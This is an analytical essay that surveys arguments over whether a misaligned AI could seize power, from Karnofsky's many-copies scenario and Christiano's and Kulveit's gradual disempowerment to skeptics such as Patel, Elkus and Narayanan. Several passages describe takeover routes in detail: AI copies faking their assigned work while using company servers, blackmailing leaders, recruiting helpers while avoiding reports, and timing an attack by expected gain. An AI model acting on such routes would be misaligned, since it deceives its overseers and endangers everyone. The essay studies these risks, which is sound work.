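An AI that needs one accomplice, like Bostrom's, can manage with the success rate of a good human recruiter. For an AI that needs a hundred, better persuasion isn't enough, and avoiding reports is the harder part. Even if it won over everyone who didn't report it, it would have only a 37 percent chance of recruiting a hundred helpers before someone reported it. To get even odds at the original success rate of 0.1 percent, it would have to cut reports from one in a hundred to about one in 140,000.

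The AI can reduce reports without superhuman charm by asking for things that nobody would think of reporting. A courier paid to move a parcel or a programmer hired to fix a server has no secret to reveal. Reports also threaten the AI's plan only if someone connects them. If the police receive a million complaints about online fraud a year, another 10,000 about strange job offers would raise the total by 1 percent and might look like ordinary fraud complaints. They would stand out, though, if they shared a phrase or a bank account and somebody was checking for that.

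Political work needs even less secrecy. A party can recruit in public, and people who dislike it can report it without revealing anything new. The AI only has to hide its own part. But opponents can also see everything the party does, copy its methods and campaign against it, so the efficient-market objection is strongest here. The AI can therefore have a small secret group with ordinary skill, or a large public movement if it has enough skill to beat every other movement. A large secret group looks out of reach, at least while people remain free to talk.

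How much social skill the AI would need depends on what it asks for. Hiring unwitting helpers takes ordinary skill. Winning over the head of an AI company might take the skill of an excellent courtier, or less if the company is already inclined to trust its product. Nobody in history has talked the leaders of several rival states into handing over their armies, so that would probably take superhuman skill.

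### When nobody is left to refuse

All of this changes if taking power requires fewer people. In the past, a ruler seizing a country needed officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, describes their ability to refuse as an implicit guardrail. Employees may reject an illegal task or tell the public about it, and most soldiers would refuse direct orders to fire on civilians. People can also walk out, and an institution that depends on their labour fails. If machines do the work, none of these restraints applies, and power may rest with whoever commands the machines. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, is about the danger that a small group could use AI to seize a state and then rule it without many people's cooperation.

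Suppose a plotter has to sound out thirty officers, and each has a 2 percent chance of informing on the plot. The chance that nobody informs is about 55 percent. If automated forces reduce the thirty officers to three, it rises to 94 percent, although the plotter is no more persuasive than before.

Fisher mainly fears human tyrants. A coup that leaves a human in charge is not an AI takeover, but it could easily become one. In the discussion of the Forethought paper, one participant argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to watch it. A misaligned AI would then have to deceive only the plotters, who have strong reasons to keep its work secret and have already removed the people who might have stopped it.

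## The view that ordinary skill, copied many times, is enough

An AI might not need to be brilliant at persuasion or engineering if there are enough copies of it. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more able than skilled professionals could defeat humanity if they rivalled it in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

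None of these copies would be superhuman, but together they might outdo the rest of civilisation and so pass Bostrom's threshold for a "superpower".

### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has trained an AI can then run a great many copies on the same chips. Karnofsky, adapting figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, supposes that around 2036 an AI that can do whatever a remote worker can do takes 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on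 fewer, so there might soon be billions of them.

Recent figures make the same calculation possible for real models. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, two thousand times less than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

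The number of tokens in a day's work is less certain. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for eight hours of such work. The table assumes that Grok 4 costs as much to run as GPT-5 and that a year has 250 workdays.

| Tokens per workday | FLOP per token | FLOP per workday | Workers for a year |
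|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^16 | 83 million |
| 240,000 | 600 billion | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 million |
| 800,000 | 100 billion | 8 × 10^16 | 25 million |
| 8 million | 600 billion | 4.8 × 10^18 | 400,000 |

The last column is 5 × 10^26 divided by the FLOP per workday and then by 250. Karnofsky's copies never sleep, so they would number 1.4 billion in these units, at least seventeen times as many as in any row of the table. Most of the difference comes from the smaller training run used in the table. Epoch finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10^30 FLOP in under five years.

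A training run's computing power may be the wrong basis for estimating how many copies of an AI could run, however. A commenter on the forum post *Counting AGIs* argues that the number it could support would matter for only a few months, because AI systems would soon be running on most of the world's chips. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If every chip supports as many workers as OpenAI's do, the worldwide total is 7 million × 17.1 ÷ 0.48, or about 250 million, equal to 5 percent of the world's working-age population. Epoch's 90 percent interval for OpenAI runs from 400,000 to 300 million, so the worldwide figure could be from 14 million to 11 billion.

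So Karnofsky's number is about right for 2025, but only if the AI has all the world's chips, not just those of the company that trained it. The total is also growing 3.3-fold a year. But these "workers" can stand in for people only on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six leading models on its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by August 2026, but that people still set the priorities and judged the results.

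### From numbers to control

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the spreading, because the copies are profitable. In his scenario, companies use them for research and trading, and later to run robots and perhaps military drones. The copies mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. They are vulnerable because most of them run in a few large data centres, which people could switch off or bomb. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without interference.

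The AIs could get a headquarters in several ways. They might give human allies a profitable invention and ask them to rent property and servers in their own names. They might blackmail a political leader or the head of an AI company. They might also stay where they are and fake the results of their assigned work while using the company's servers for their own plans. The AIs at the headquarters then earn money, expand and arm themselves until governments hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. When these AIs are ready to attack, copies elsewhere stop serving their owners.

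Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of copies small wouldn't remove the danger, because chips that could run more copies would be everywhere. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy could rent a few servers, earn money and multiply.

The headquarters would be hard to hide. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) cautions against assuming that an AI can be cloned without limit because it lives in a virtual world, since even the models of the time needed dozens of chips just to store them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Epoch's rate of about fifteen workers per chip, a million copies would need about 70,000 chips and 75 megawatts, roughly the electricity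 used by 60,000 American homes. A company could run such a site openly, but it would have to outbid other customers for the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) concludes that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only 3.4-fold.

Faking work on a company's servers avoids both problems, since the company has already bought the chips and pays for the power. This makes it the most practical of Karnofsky's options, but its success depends on how well the company monitors its AI systems. Recruiting allies is riskier, because anyone the copies approach might report them.

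Karnofsky's argument doesn't require a superhuman persuader, and no single copy has to be a superhuman engineer, but together the copies must produce enough military strength to defeat everyone else. Hundreds of millions of extra researchers might do that quickly, or they might spend years waiting for test results, as other researchers do.

### When firms and states stop needing people

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a scenario with no secret central command. AI systems learn by trial and error to achieve whatever their owners can measure. Such a system can learn this way to make Bob vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not to help him decide whether she deserves his vote. Automated companies therefore raise their profits, in the end mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and automated police forces reduce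 complaints by suppressing them. People fix these faults until the systems become too complicated for them to follow. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second half of the story, some of the systems want influence for its own sake. They behave well because systems that do so are given more responsibility. Eventually the world depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which the systems would have no reason to cooperate. The change might also be quiet, with generals giving an order one day and finding that the machines ignore it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". The people couldn't later reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be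 an AI that didn't want them to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people would lose control of institutions even if no AI sought power. People control firms and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But firms and governments also serve people because they can't function without them. For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to workers, who spend it, so firms profit by making what workers want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they usually need people to obey the law without being forced. The paper traces public education and wider political rights partly to these needs.

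AI could remove the need for people step by step. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. A manager who keeps the engineer may lose business to one who doesn't. A government that insists on human soldiers may fear a neighbour that has automated its army. This could happen without anyone believing a lie or joining a plot, as long as AI systems do ordinary work well and cheaply.

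Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or other outside income, to show how a state behaves when it can fund itself without its citizens. Such a state doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state living on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it might not need a human army either. It would need its citizens less, and they would become more dependent on it if it paid them an income to replace their wages.

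The warning signs might also come late. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic simulations, wages rise early in automation, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. Workers would have the most reason to resist just as they were losing the power to strike.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of this kind leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback in which each loss of influence leads to more, but none that would slow the process. People act on expectations as well as on events. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin it by making customers withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation alone that AI will make people powerless could set off mass movements and conflict while workers and soldiers are still needed.

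This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think companies will use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and that whoever holds out will lose to competitors. That reply works best if resistance stays local. A union in one firm or a ban in one country would hardly matter, but an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips might make a difference.

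Gradual disempowerment could also end in a takeover, because it would leave people unable to stop a misaligned AI that later tried to take control. By then the AI would need hardly any social or engineering skill.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's count matters only if the copies are on the same side. If 250 million copies served different owners, many would compete with one another, and some would guard against the rest. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate, and asks what would happen next.

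Copies of one model have some advantages over human conspirators. They can communicate as easily as people do by email, and they probably have similar goals. Wei Dai, in a comment on *What failure looks like*, adds that AI systems could merge their goals or turn themselves into copies of one another, which would avoid most of the bargaining and mistrust found in large human organisations. A country that let its AI-run companies merge would then outcompete one that forbade it. In the AI 2027 scenario, even rival countries' AI systems strike a deal. There is also some evidence from real systems. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated without anyone planning it.

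Copies of an AI with similar goals won't necessarily cooperate. If each copy wants its own company to win, copies in rival companies are opponents. But if they all want the same change in the world, such as more computing power for AIs like them, they have good reason to help one another.

Secrecy also works differently among copies than among people. If a million people shared a secret and each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 22,000. Copies of one model are far from independent, so perhaps almost none would talk, or very many would. For the same reason, if investigators can get one copy to reveal its plans in a test, they have probably learned what the others would do.

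Bales points out that whether different AI systems would form an alliance depends partly on whether people have something to offer them, and on whether the systems can make reliable agreements with one another more easily than with us. Christiano's story requires less coordination than Karnofsky's, because each system can notice the same moment of weakness without prior agreement. The story Kulveit and colleagues tell requires no coordination.

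### Trade or force

Karnofsky's copies are probably in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need them or be threatened by them. Even there, Bales doubts that force is the best method. Countries often trade for the products of other countries' labour because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. If AI systems used force, people would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and other AI systems might join them.

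Trade might also discourage war, since war would interrupt it. Bales cites research finding that two countries that trade with each other are less likely to fight, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. The second finding suggests that if many AI systems can trade with each other, they might depend less on trade with people, which could make war with people more likely.

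Suppose an AI can safely acquire 30 percent of the world's resources by trading, or try to take everything by force and get nothing if it fails. If it wants to maximise its expected resources, force is better only when its chance of success is above 30 percent, so with a 20 percent chance it trades. If ten years of trading raise the chance to 90 percent, it may then attack, unless by that time trade would bring it more than 90 percent of the world's resources.

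So trade may only postpone an attack, and even if it makes an attack unnecessary, the AI may still end up owning almost everything. Bales notes that trade can give one party power over others, a complaint critics have made about both the World Bank and China's Belt and Road lending. The caveat counts strongly against an early uprising by Karnofsky's copies, but hardly at all against gradual disempowerment, which happens through trade.

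### Law and property

If property rights hold, job loss might not ruin people. If the economy grew tenfold and share values kept pace, shareholders would become ten times richer without working. Retired people already live on savings and pensions, and nobody proposes to confiscate their homes because they no longer work. AI-run companies would also have reason to respect the law, since they would rely on contracts with one another.

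This protects owners better than workers, most of whom own little that would pay them an income. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to bid up the price of land and energy, so that even a comfortable pension might no longer cover food and heating. Owners can also lose control of what they own. In Christiano's story, investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

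Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can have a large income that doesn't come from its voters and still answer to them. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts, police and army. If machines did that work, voters and shareholders would keep their rights only as long as the machines obeyed the law. One commenter on *What failure looks like* complains that readers think Christiano's story has no robot armies, and argues that by that stage every effective army would consist of robots.

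## The skeptical view: intelligence does not readily become power

Every AI takeover story includes a step from being very capable to being in charge. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, finds a version of this one in four speakers. They argue that AI will overtake human intelligence and that humans won't be able to control it, because a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Skeptics doubt that control follows so readily from intelligence. They point out that the cleverest people rarely rule, that rulers depend on authority and trust that others give them, and that people are very good at spoiling one another's plans.

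### Why physicists don't run the world

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and Patel suspects that even height might be a better predictor of extreme power. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doesn't think skill at those tasks is closely correlated with power.

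All this evidence comes from humans, who may differ very little in ability compared with the gap between them and a superintelligence. A sample that covers only a narrow band of some quantity will show a weaker correlation between that quantity and anything it affects, which statisticians call range restriction. If every car in a race has between 500 and 510 horsepower, the finishing order will depend on drivers, tyres and luck, and horsepower will have almost no correlation with winning, even though a car with 50 horsepower would not have a fair chance against them.

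The effect can be large. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and power among people is *r* = 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a population where intelligence varies *k* times as widely and everything else that affects power varies as before, the correlation would be *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²), provided the same straight-line relationship holds throughout. That is 0.52 when *k* = 3 and 0.90 when *k* = 10. One of Patel's readers makes the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

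However, the formula is valid only if the straight line continues, and it might not. A car with 5,000 horsepower could spin its wheels instead of going faster. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania mentions his earlier article on diminishing returns to intelligence and suggests that arguments about IQ have primed people to put humans, animals and machines on a single linear scale. Range restriction is a reason to discount the human evidence, but it gives no reason to think that power keeps rising with intelligence. If the correlation among people were zero, the formula would still give zero however wide the range.

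The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, says that takeover scenarios "commit the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power", when the two traits merely happened to come together in our species. He adds that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. Pinker is disputing the premise that a misaligned AI will exist and want control. The usual argument for that premise, instrumental convergence, does not assume inborn ambition.

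Pinker's distinction also weakens Patel's examples. If intelligence and ambition are separate traits, many clever people lack power because they never tried to get it. In a 2016 talk with the same title as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski describes a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. The roommate is a good example of an intelligent being that doesn't want to conquer anything, but his case is not evidence of how far he would have got if he had wanted to.

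### Firms, copies and the inventor's grave

Patel does think intelligence brings power, but mainly to groups. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how the nation fares. The proposed explanation is spillovers: smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like space shuttles. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

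The national figures are weaker evidence than they look. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual cases because individual luck cancels out. Richer countries also have better schools and nutrition, so some of the relationship probably runs from wealth to test scores. But Trevithick's story doesn't depend on those figures, and most people would accept that invention has increased the power of societies more than that of inventors.

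But this is hardly reassuring about AI, because Patel's automated firms resemble the companies in Christiano's scenario, which leave people unable to regain control. A commenter on the essay adds that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. Trevithick gained little from the steam engine because other people got the benefit. If the inventor, manufacturer, investor and admiral were all copies with the same goals, it wouldn't matter to them which one got the money.

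The skeptic can answer that AI won't be so unified. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect AI to be plural, social and deeply entangled with people, rather than one enormous mind. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), arguing that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences because they can do things no individual can. People have lived among them for centuries without losing control of the world.

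People have also supplied all the labour, which gives them leverage over these institutions. Weyl warns that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that keeps them stable. Patel's automated firms, if fully automated, would be Weyl's superintelligences without the people.

### Power that other people give

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us about where power comes from, because they were designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, Patel argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and that government gives the president a great deal of authority that a cleverer person without the office lacks.

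*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on LessWrong, uses the term "keyholder" power for power that comes from having credentials or a status that others recognize. A rich person is powerful because banks and companies respond to that person's password, signature and identity papers. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Aragorn has many skills, but he becomes king because he is the heir, and Gandalf can't be king however wise he is. The post compares intelligence, by contrast, to what hackers call privilege escalation, in which an intruder with few permissions finds an unintended way to get more.

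The post also holds that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to existing power, which favours incumbents. Suppose a brilliant newcomer starts with $1,000 and earns 30 percent a year, while an established fortune of $1 billion earns 5 percent. The newcomer needs about 65 years to catch up. A newcomer whose money grew tenfold every year would need about six. A late start therefore matters a lot for someone who is merely better than the best investors, but much less for someone who is vastly better.

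The post's author thinks a superintelligence that was smart enough relative to everyone else could make such a leap, perhaps with nanotechnology, but can't name any individual who has done something so drastic since people invented keyholder power. Leaps may also become harder as more of the world is put behind locks. The author suggests that political leaders find the risk hard to believe because they know keyholder power better than anyone, but have only seen people with roughly human intelligence try to get around it. The outsiders and self-taught researchers who worry most about AI may think too little about keyholder power. These suggestions give reasons why either group might be wrong, but don't show which one is.

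One weakness of keyholder power is that a lock opens for anyone who has the key, not just its rightful owner. A bank's computer, for example, lets anyone with the password move the money. A reader of the post compares the idea to security systems built on digital keys that users can share but can't forge, and points out that nothing in the physical world is truly unforgeable.

People may also hand control to AI voluntarily. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Arvind Narayanan, a skeptic about superintelligence, seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big company decisions. Such an AI adviser wouldn't need anyone to regard it as legitimate, because the chief executive already is. In a discussion beneath *Three Notions of "Power"*, one reader worries that once intelligence is cheap, formal hierarchies will contain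 only "scheming viziers", advisers who bow to the ruler but run the country themselves.

People can take back the authority they grant an AI. A board can stop listening to an AI adviser, and a bank can freeze an account, but only if somebody notices the problem in time and the company can manage without the AI. Patel's claim about authority is therefore strongest while AI systems are new and easy to replace, and it weakens as people come to depend on them.

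### Force without legitimacy

Rulers need legitimacy because they depend on other people. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* shows how different the things we call power can be. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys brought him presents and made a show of submission, but he often gave them more valuable presents in return, so his dominance didn't make him good at getting things out of people. Kevin Systrom had bargaining power after selling Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, although the company had only 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty, a farmer who used cowpox to protect his family from smallpox, simply got what he wanted.

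Jesty's case fits poorly with Patel's argument. Money could not have bought Jesty's remedy, because hardly anyone could tell it from the many fakes. He needed a correct idea and an infected cow, but no authority beyond his own household. Wentworth expects capable AI systems to care little for dominance, which looks to him like a crude way evolution found to avoid harmful fights. He also thinks hierarchies scale poorly because everything has to pass through the person at the top, whereas prices let strangers coordinate in a market.

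Several readers think Wentworth has left out brute physical control. One gives the example of a person with a powerful gun and a charging grizzly bear. The person needs no clever idea, makes no bargain and doesn't care whether the bear submits. The same reader imagines an AI that builds factories on the sea floor from materials it gathers itself. Governments order it to stop, then attack, and it releases a disease that kills more than 99 percent of humanity within a month. The reader compares this to someone spraying an inconvenient wasps' nest without trying to rule the wasps.

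Another reader would still call that dominance, because they see dominance mainly as the ability to make credible threats. The disagreement is partly about the word, but Patel's argument has a gap under either meaning, because the owner of automated weapons can carry out a threat without any soldier's loyalty.

The sea-floor example assumes that the AI already has an industrial base, which no AI has. Its author may be right that an AI with such a base wouldn't have to be superintelligent to win. But until an AI has one, it has to get its machines and materials from people, who can ask who it is and why it wants them.

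### Friction

Even if an AI persuades people to help it, they may help badly. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus borrows the term "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the ways plans go wrong in practice, as when information proves false, men and machines break down, or other people get in the way. Elkus complains that in AI takeover stories only the humans suffer from friction. The AI in these stories depends on people for every physical act, yet they always do what it wants.

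Elkus contrasts this with Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely alone and relied on Russia's secret services to learn how Ukrainians would react. Nobody had the power to contradict him, so informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and Putin heard what he wanted to hear. An AI on a server might have the same trouble, because it too would learn much of what it knows about the world from people's reports.

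Elkus also observes that people who study AI have thought a lot about how machines might twist human instructions, but very little about how humans might twist a machine's. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Fake users also produce fake clicks for fake businesses, so an AI that bought influence online might end up paying to reach bots. The people it targeted would also have their own AI tools to deceive it.

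This is a strong objection to any plan that requires many people to tell the AI the truth and do exactly as it asks, but it is much weaker against a plan that can tolerate some failures. An AI can check for itself whether a server it has rented is running, and if it hires a hundred contractors and thirty cheat it, it can hire thirty more. The would-be plotter in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* backs many candidates for the same reason.

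Elkus sees the Covid-19 pandemic as another case of great collective intelligence failing at a simple task. Public health bodies had enormous powers of analysis, but they couldn't get Americans to wear masks. Elkus accepts that these bodies didn't think as one, but answers that an AI spread over many machines might not either. A bigger difference is that a mask campaign needs most of the population to cooperate every day, whereas some takeover plans need one accomplice. During the same pandemic, drug companies developed effective vaccines in under a year, and many people then refused to take them. Invention turned out to be easier than persuasion, as a believer in the engineering route would expect, though it still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

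Cegłowski makes a similar argument with cats. Stephen Hawking could have studied feline motives for years and still failed to talk his cat into its carrier. Cegłowski says an AI on a server would have the same problem, since it would have no body and could only use words. Einstein was physically able to pick up a cat, but he too would have had to use force rather than intelligence, and the cat might have resisted successfully. Cegłowski also cites the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. Soldiers attacked the birds with machine guns mounted on trucks, but the emus scattered and the campaign failed.

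Hawking could have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier. The example is a reminder that an AI needs some way to act physically, but it isn't evidence that an AI would struggle to hire people to act for it. The emus survived the machine guns but gained no say over what happens to Australia. If humanity did as well as the emus, many people would be alive, but an AI could still control the world's future.

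Elkus grants that none of these objections decisively refutes takeover scenarios. But they make a detailed plot less believable with each additional person who has to behave as the AI expects.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think it is misleading to ask how intelligent an AI is. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divides intelligence into "capability and power". By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what Bales calls "power to". They argue that humans gained this power by using tools and that AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people.

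Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), restate the thesis as a claim that a long causal chain separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Benefits and dangers arise when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on an AI's power also lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious, and controllers would still need retraining if someone designed a better system.

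Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* consider where AI could far exceed human ability and list three limits on what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, and a machine with more of it wins easily. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, so there may be little room to improve on the best human work. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet. Narayanan concludes that most tasks aren't like chess.

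Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Scott Alexander objected that evolution put no pressure on our ancestors to forecast well, so there is no reason to think humans are anywhere near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology doesn't fix human ability, because it grows with better data, training and tools. They think skilled teams are already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that would remain for anyone with the same information.

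Even if both predictions are right, an AI that only equalled the best human forecasters could still run many copies of itself, which is all Karnofsky's argument requires. People could also help an AI without acting against their own interests as they see them. A landlord might rent it a warehouse for the income, and customers might buy from an automated firm because it offers them a better price. The predictions therefore count against an AI that must talk generals into surrendering their armies much more than against one that can buy what it needs.

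Comparing an AI with people who have AI also assumes that the people's AI is on their side. If copies of one misaligned model were advising the police, the bank and the newspaper, those tools would not make up for the human disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The skeptical argument depends heavily on that claim. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. That concession matters more now than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it, because OpenAI's research staff already rely heavily on AI agents.

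### Doubts that reach the engineering route

Trevithick's engine worked, even though its inventor died poor. To get rich from it, he needed investors, customers and courts to cooperate, but the engine only had to hold its steam. A weapon that no army can resist would also work without that kind of cooperation. Whether clever people win elections, whether anyone regards an AI as legitimate and whether people are stubborn or dishonest therefore matter greatly to the social route, but they matter to an engineering route only while the AI needs people to supply it, work for it or leave it alone.

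Other doubts would remain even if everyone on Earth wanted to help the AI. Cegłowski argues that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any one mind. He cites the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He also argues that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would take them centuries to make microchips again. They would know how a chip works, but would lack mines, pure chemicals and the machines needed to build chipmaking equipment.

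An AI in a data centre is much better off than a castaway, because it can read most of what people have written and order parts from companies that already know how to make them. It would be more like the chip designers if it tried to replace those companies, which it would have to do before it could survive without them. How long that would take depends on the factories, robots and power stations that people have already built for it.

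The knowledge limit in Narayanan's slides applies here too, because if nobody knows how a drug or a molecular machine will behave in practice, somebody has to find out. Cegłowski adds that a mind learning from the physical world has to observe events as they happen, over seconds or longer, however fast its chips are. A brilliant theorist may need far fewer experiments than an ordinary one, and perhaps hardly any for some inventions. But if an AI does need a six-month trial, it can't use charm, money or an army to get the result in a week.

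## What human dominance over other species shows

People may differ too little in intelligence for the careers of physicists and presidents to show what a much larger gap would do. Many writers on AI compare species instead. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and gorillas and decide what happens to both. These writers argue that a machine much cleverer than humans would likewise decide what happens to us.

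### Gorillas and "Squishy Things"

According to the publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but "we have cleverer brains", and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom argues that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI, describes the world five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells and venom, and no species was winning. Then came human ancestors, the "Squishy Things", which had no natural weapons and fingers too weak to break a tree. The idea that they would one day make steel or manipulate DNA would have seemed absurd. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they say that an AI on the internet can do nothing interesting unless somebody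 builds it a robot body. He answers skeptics who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, by pointing out that human intelligence produced both.

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Humanity's Special Power", by which they mean intelligence. They use the word for more than book learning. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, applies it to anything that predicts events or steers them towards a goal, including the stock market, which forecasts company results better than almost any individual. This broad definition is open to Patel's complaint that it comes close to defining intelligence as power.

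### Elephants, mice and leopards

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it compared to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

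Brain size is a poor measure of what a brain can do. A human brain is about three times as big as a chimpanzee's. An elephant's, at about five kilograms, is more than ten thousand times as big as a mouse's, yet elephants don't dominate mice. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells of an African elephant's brain and found only 5.6 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. Nearly all of the elephant's other neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

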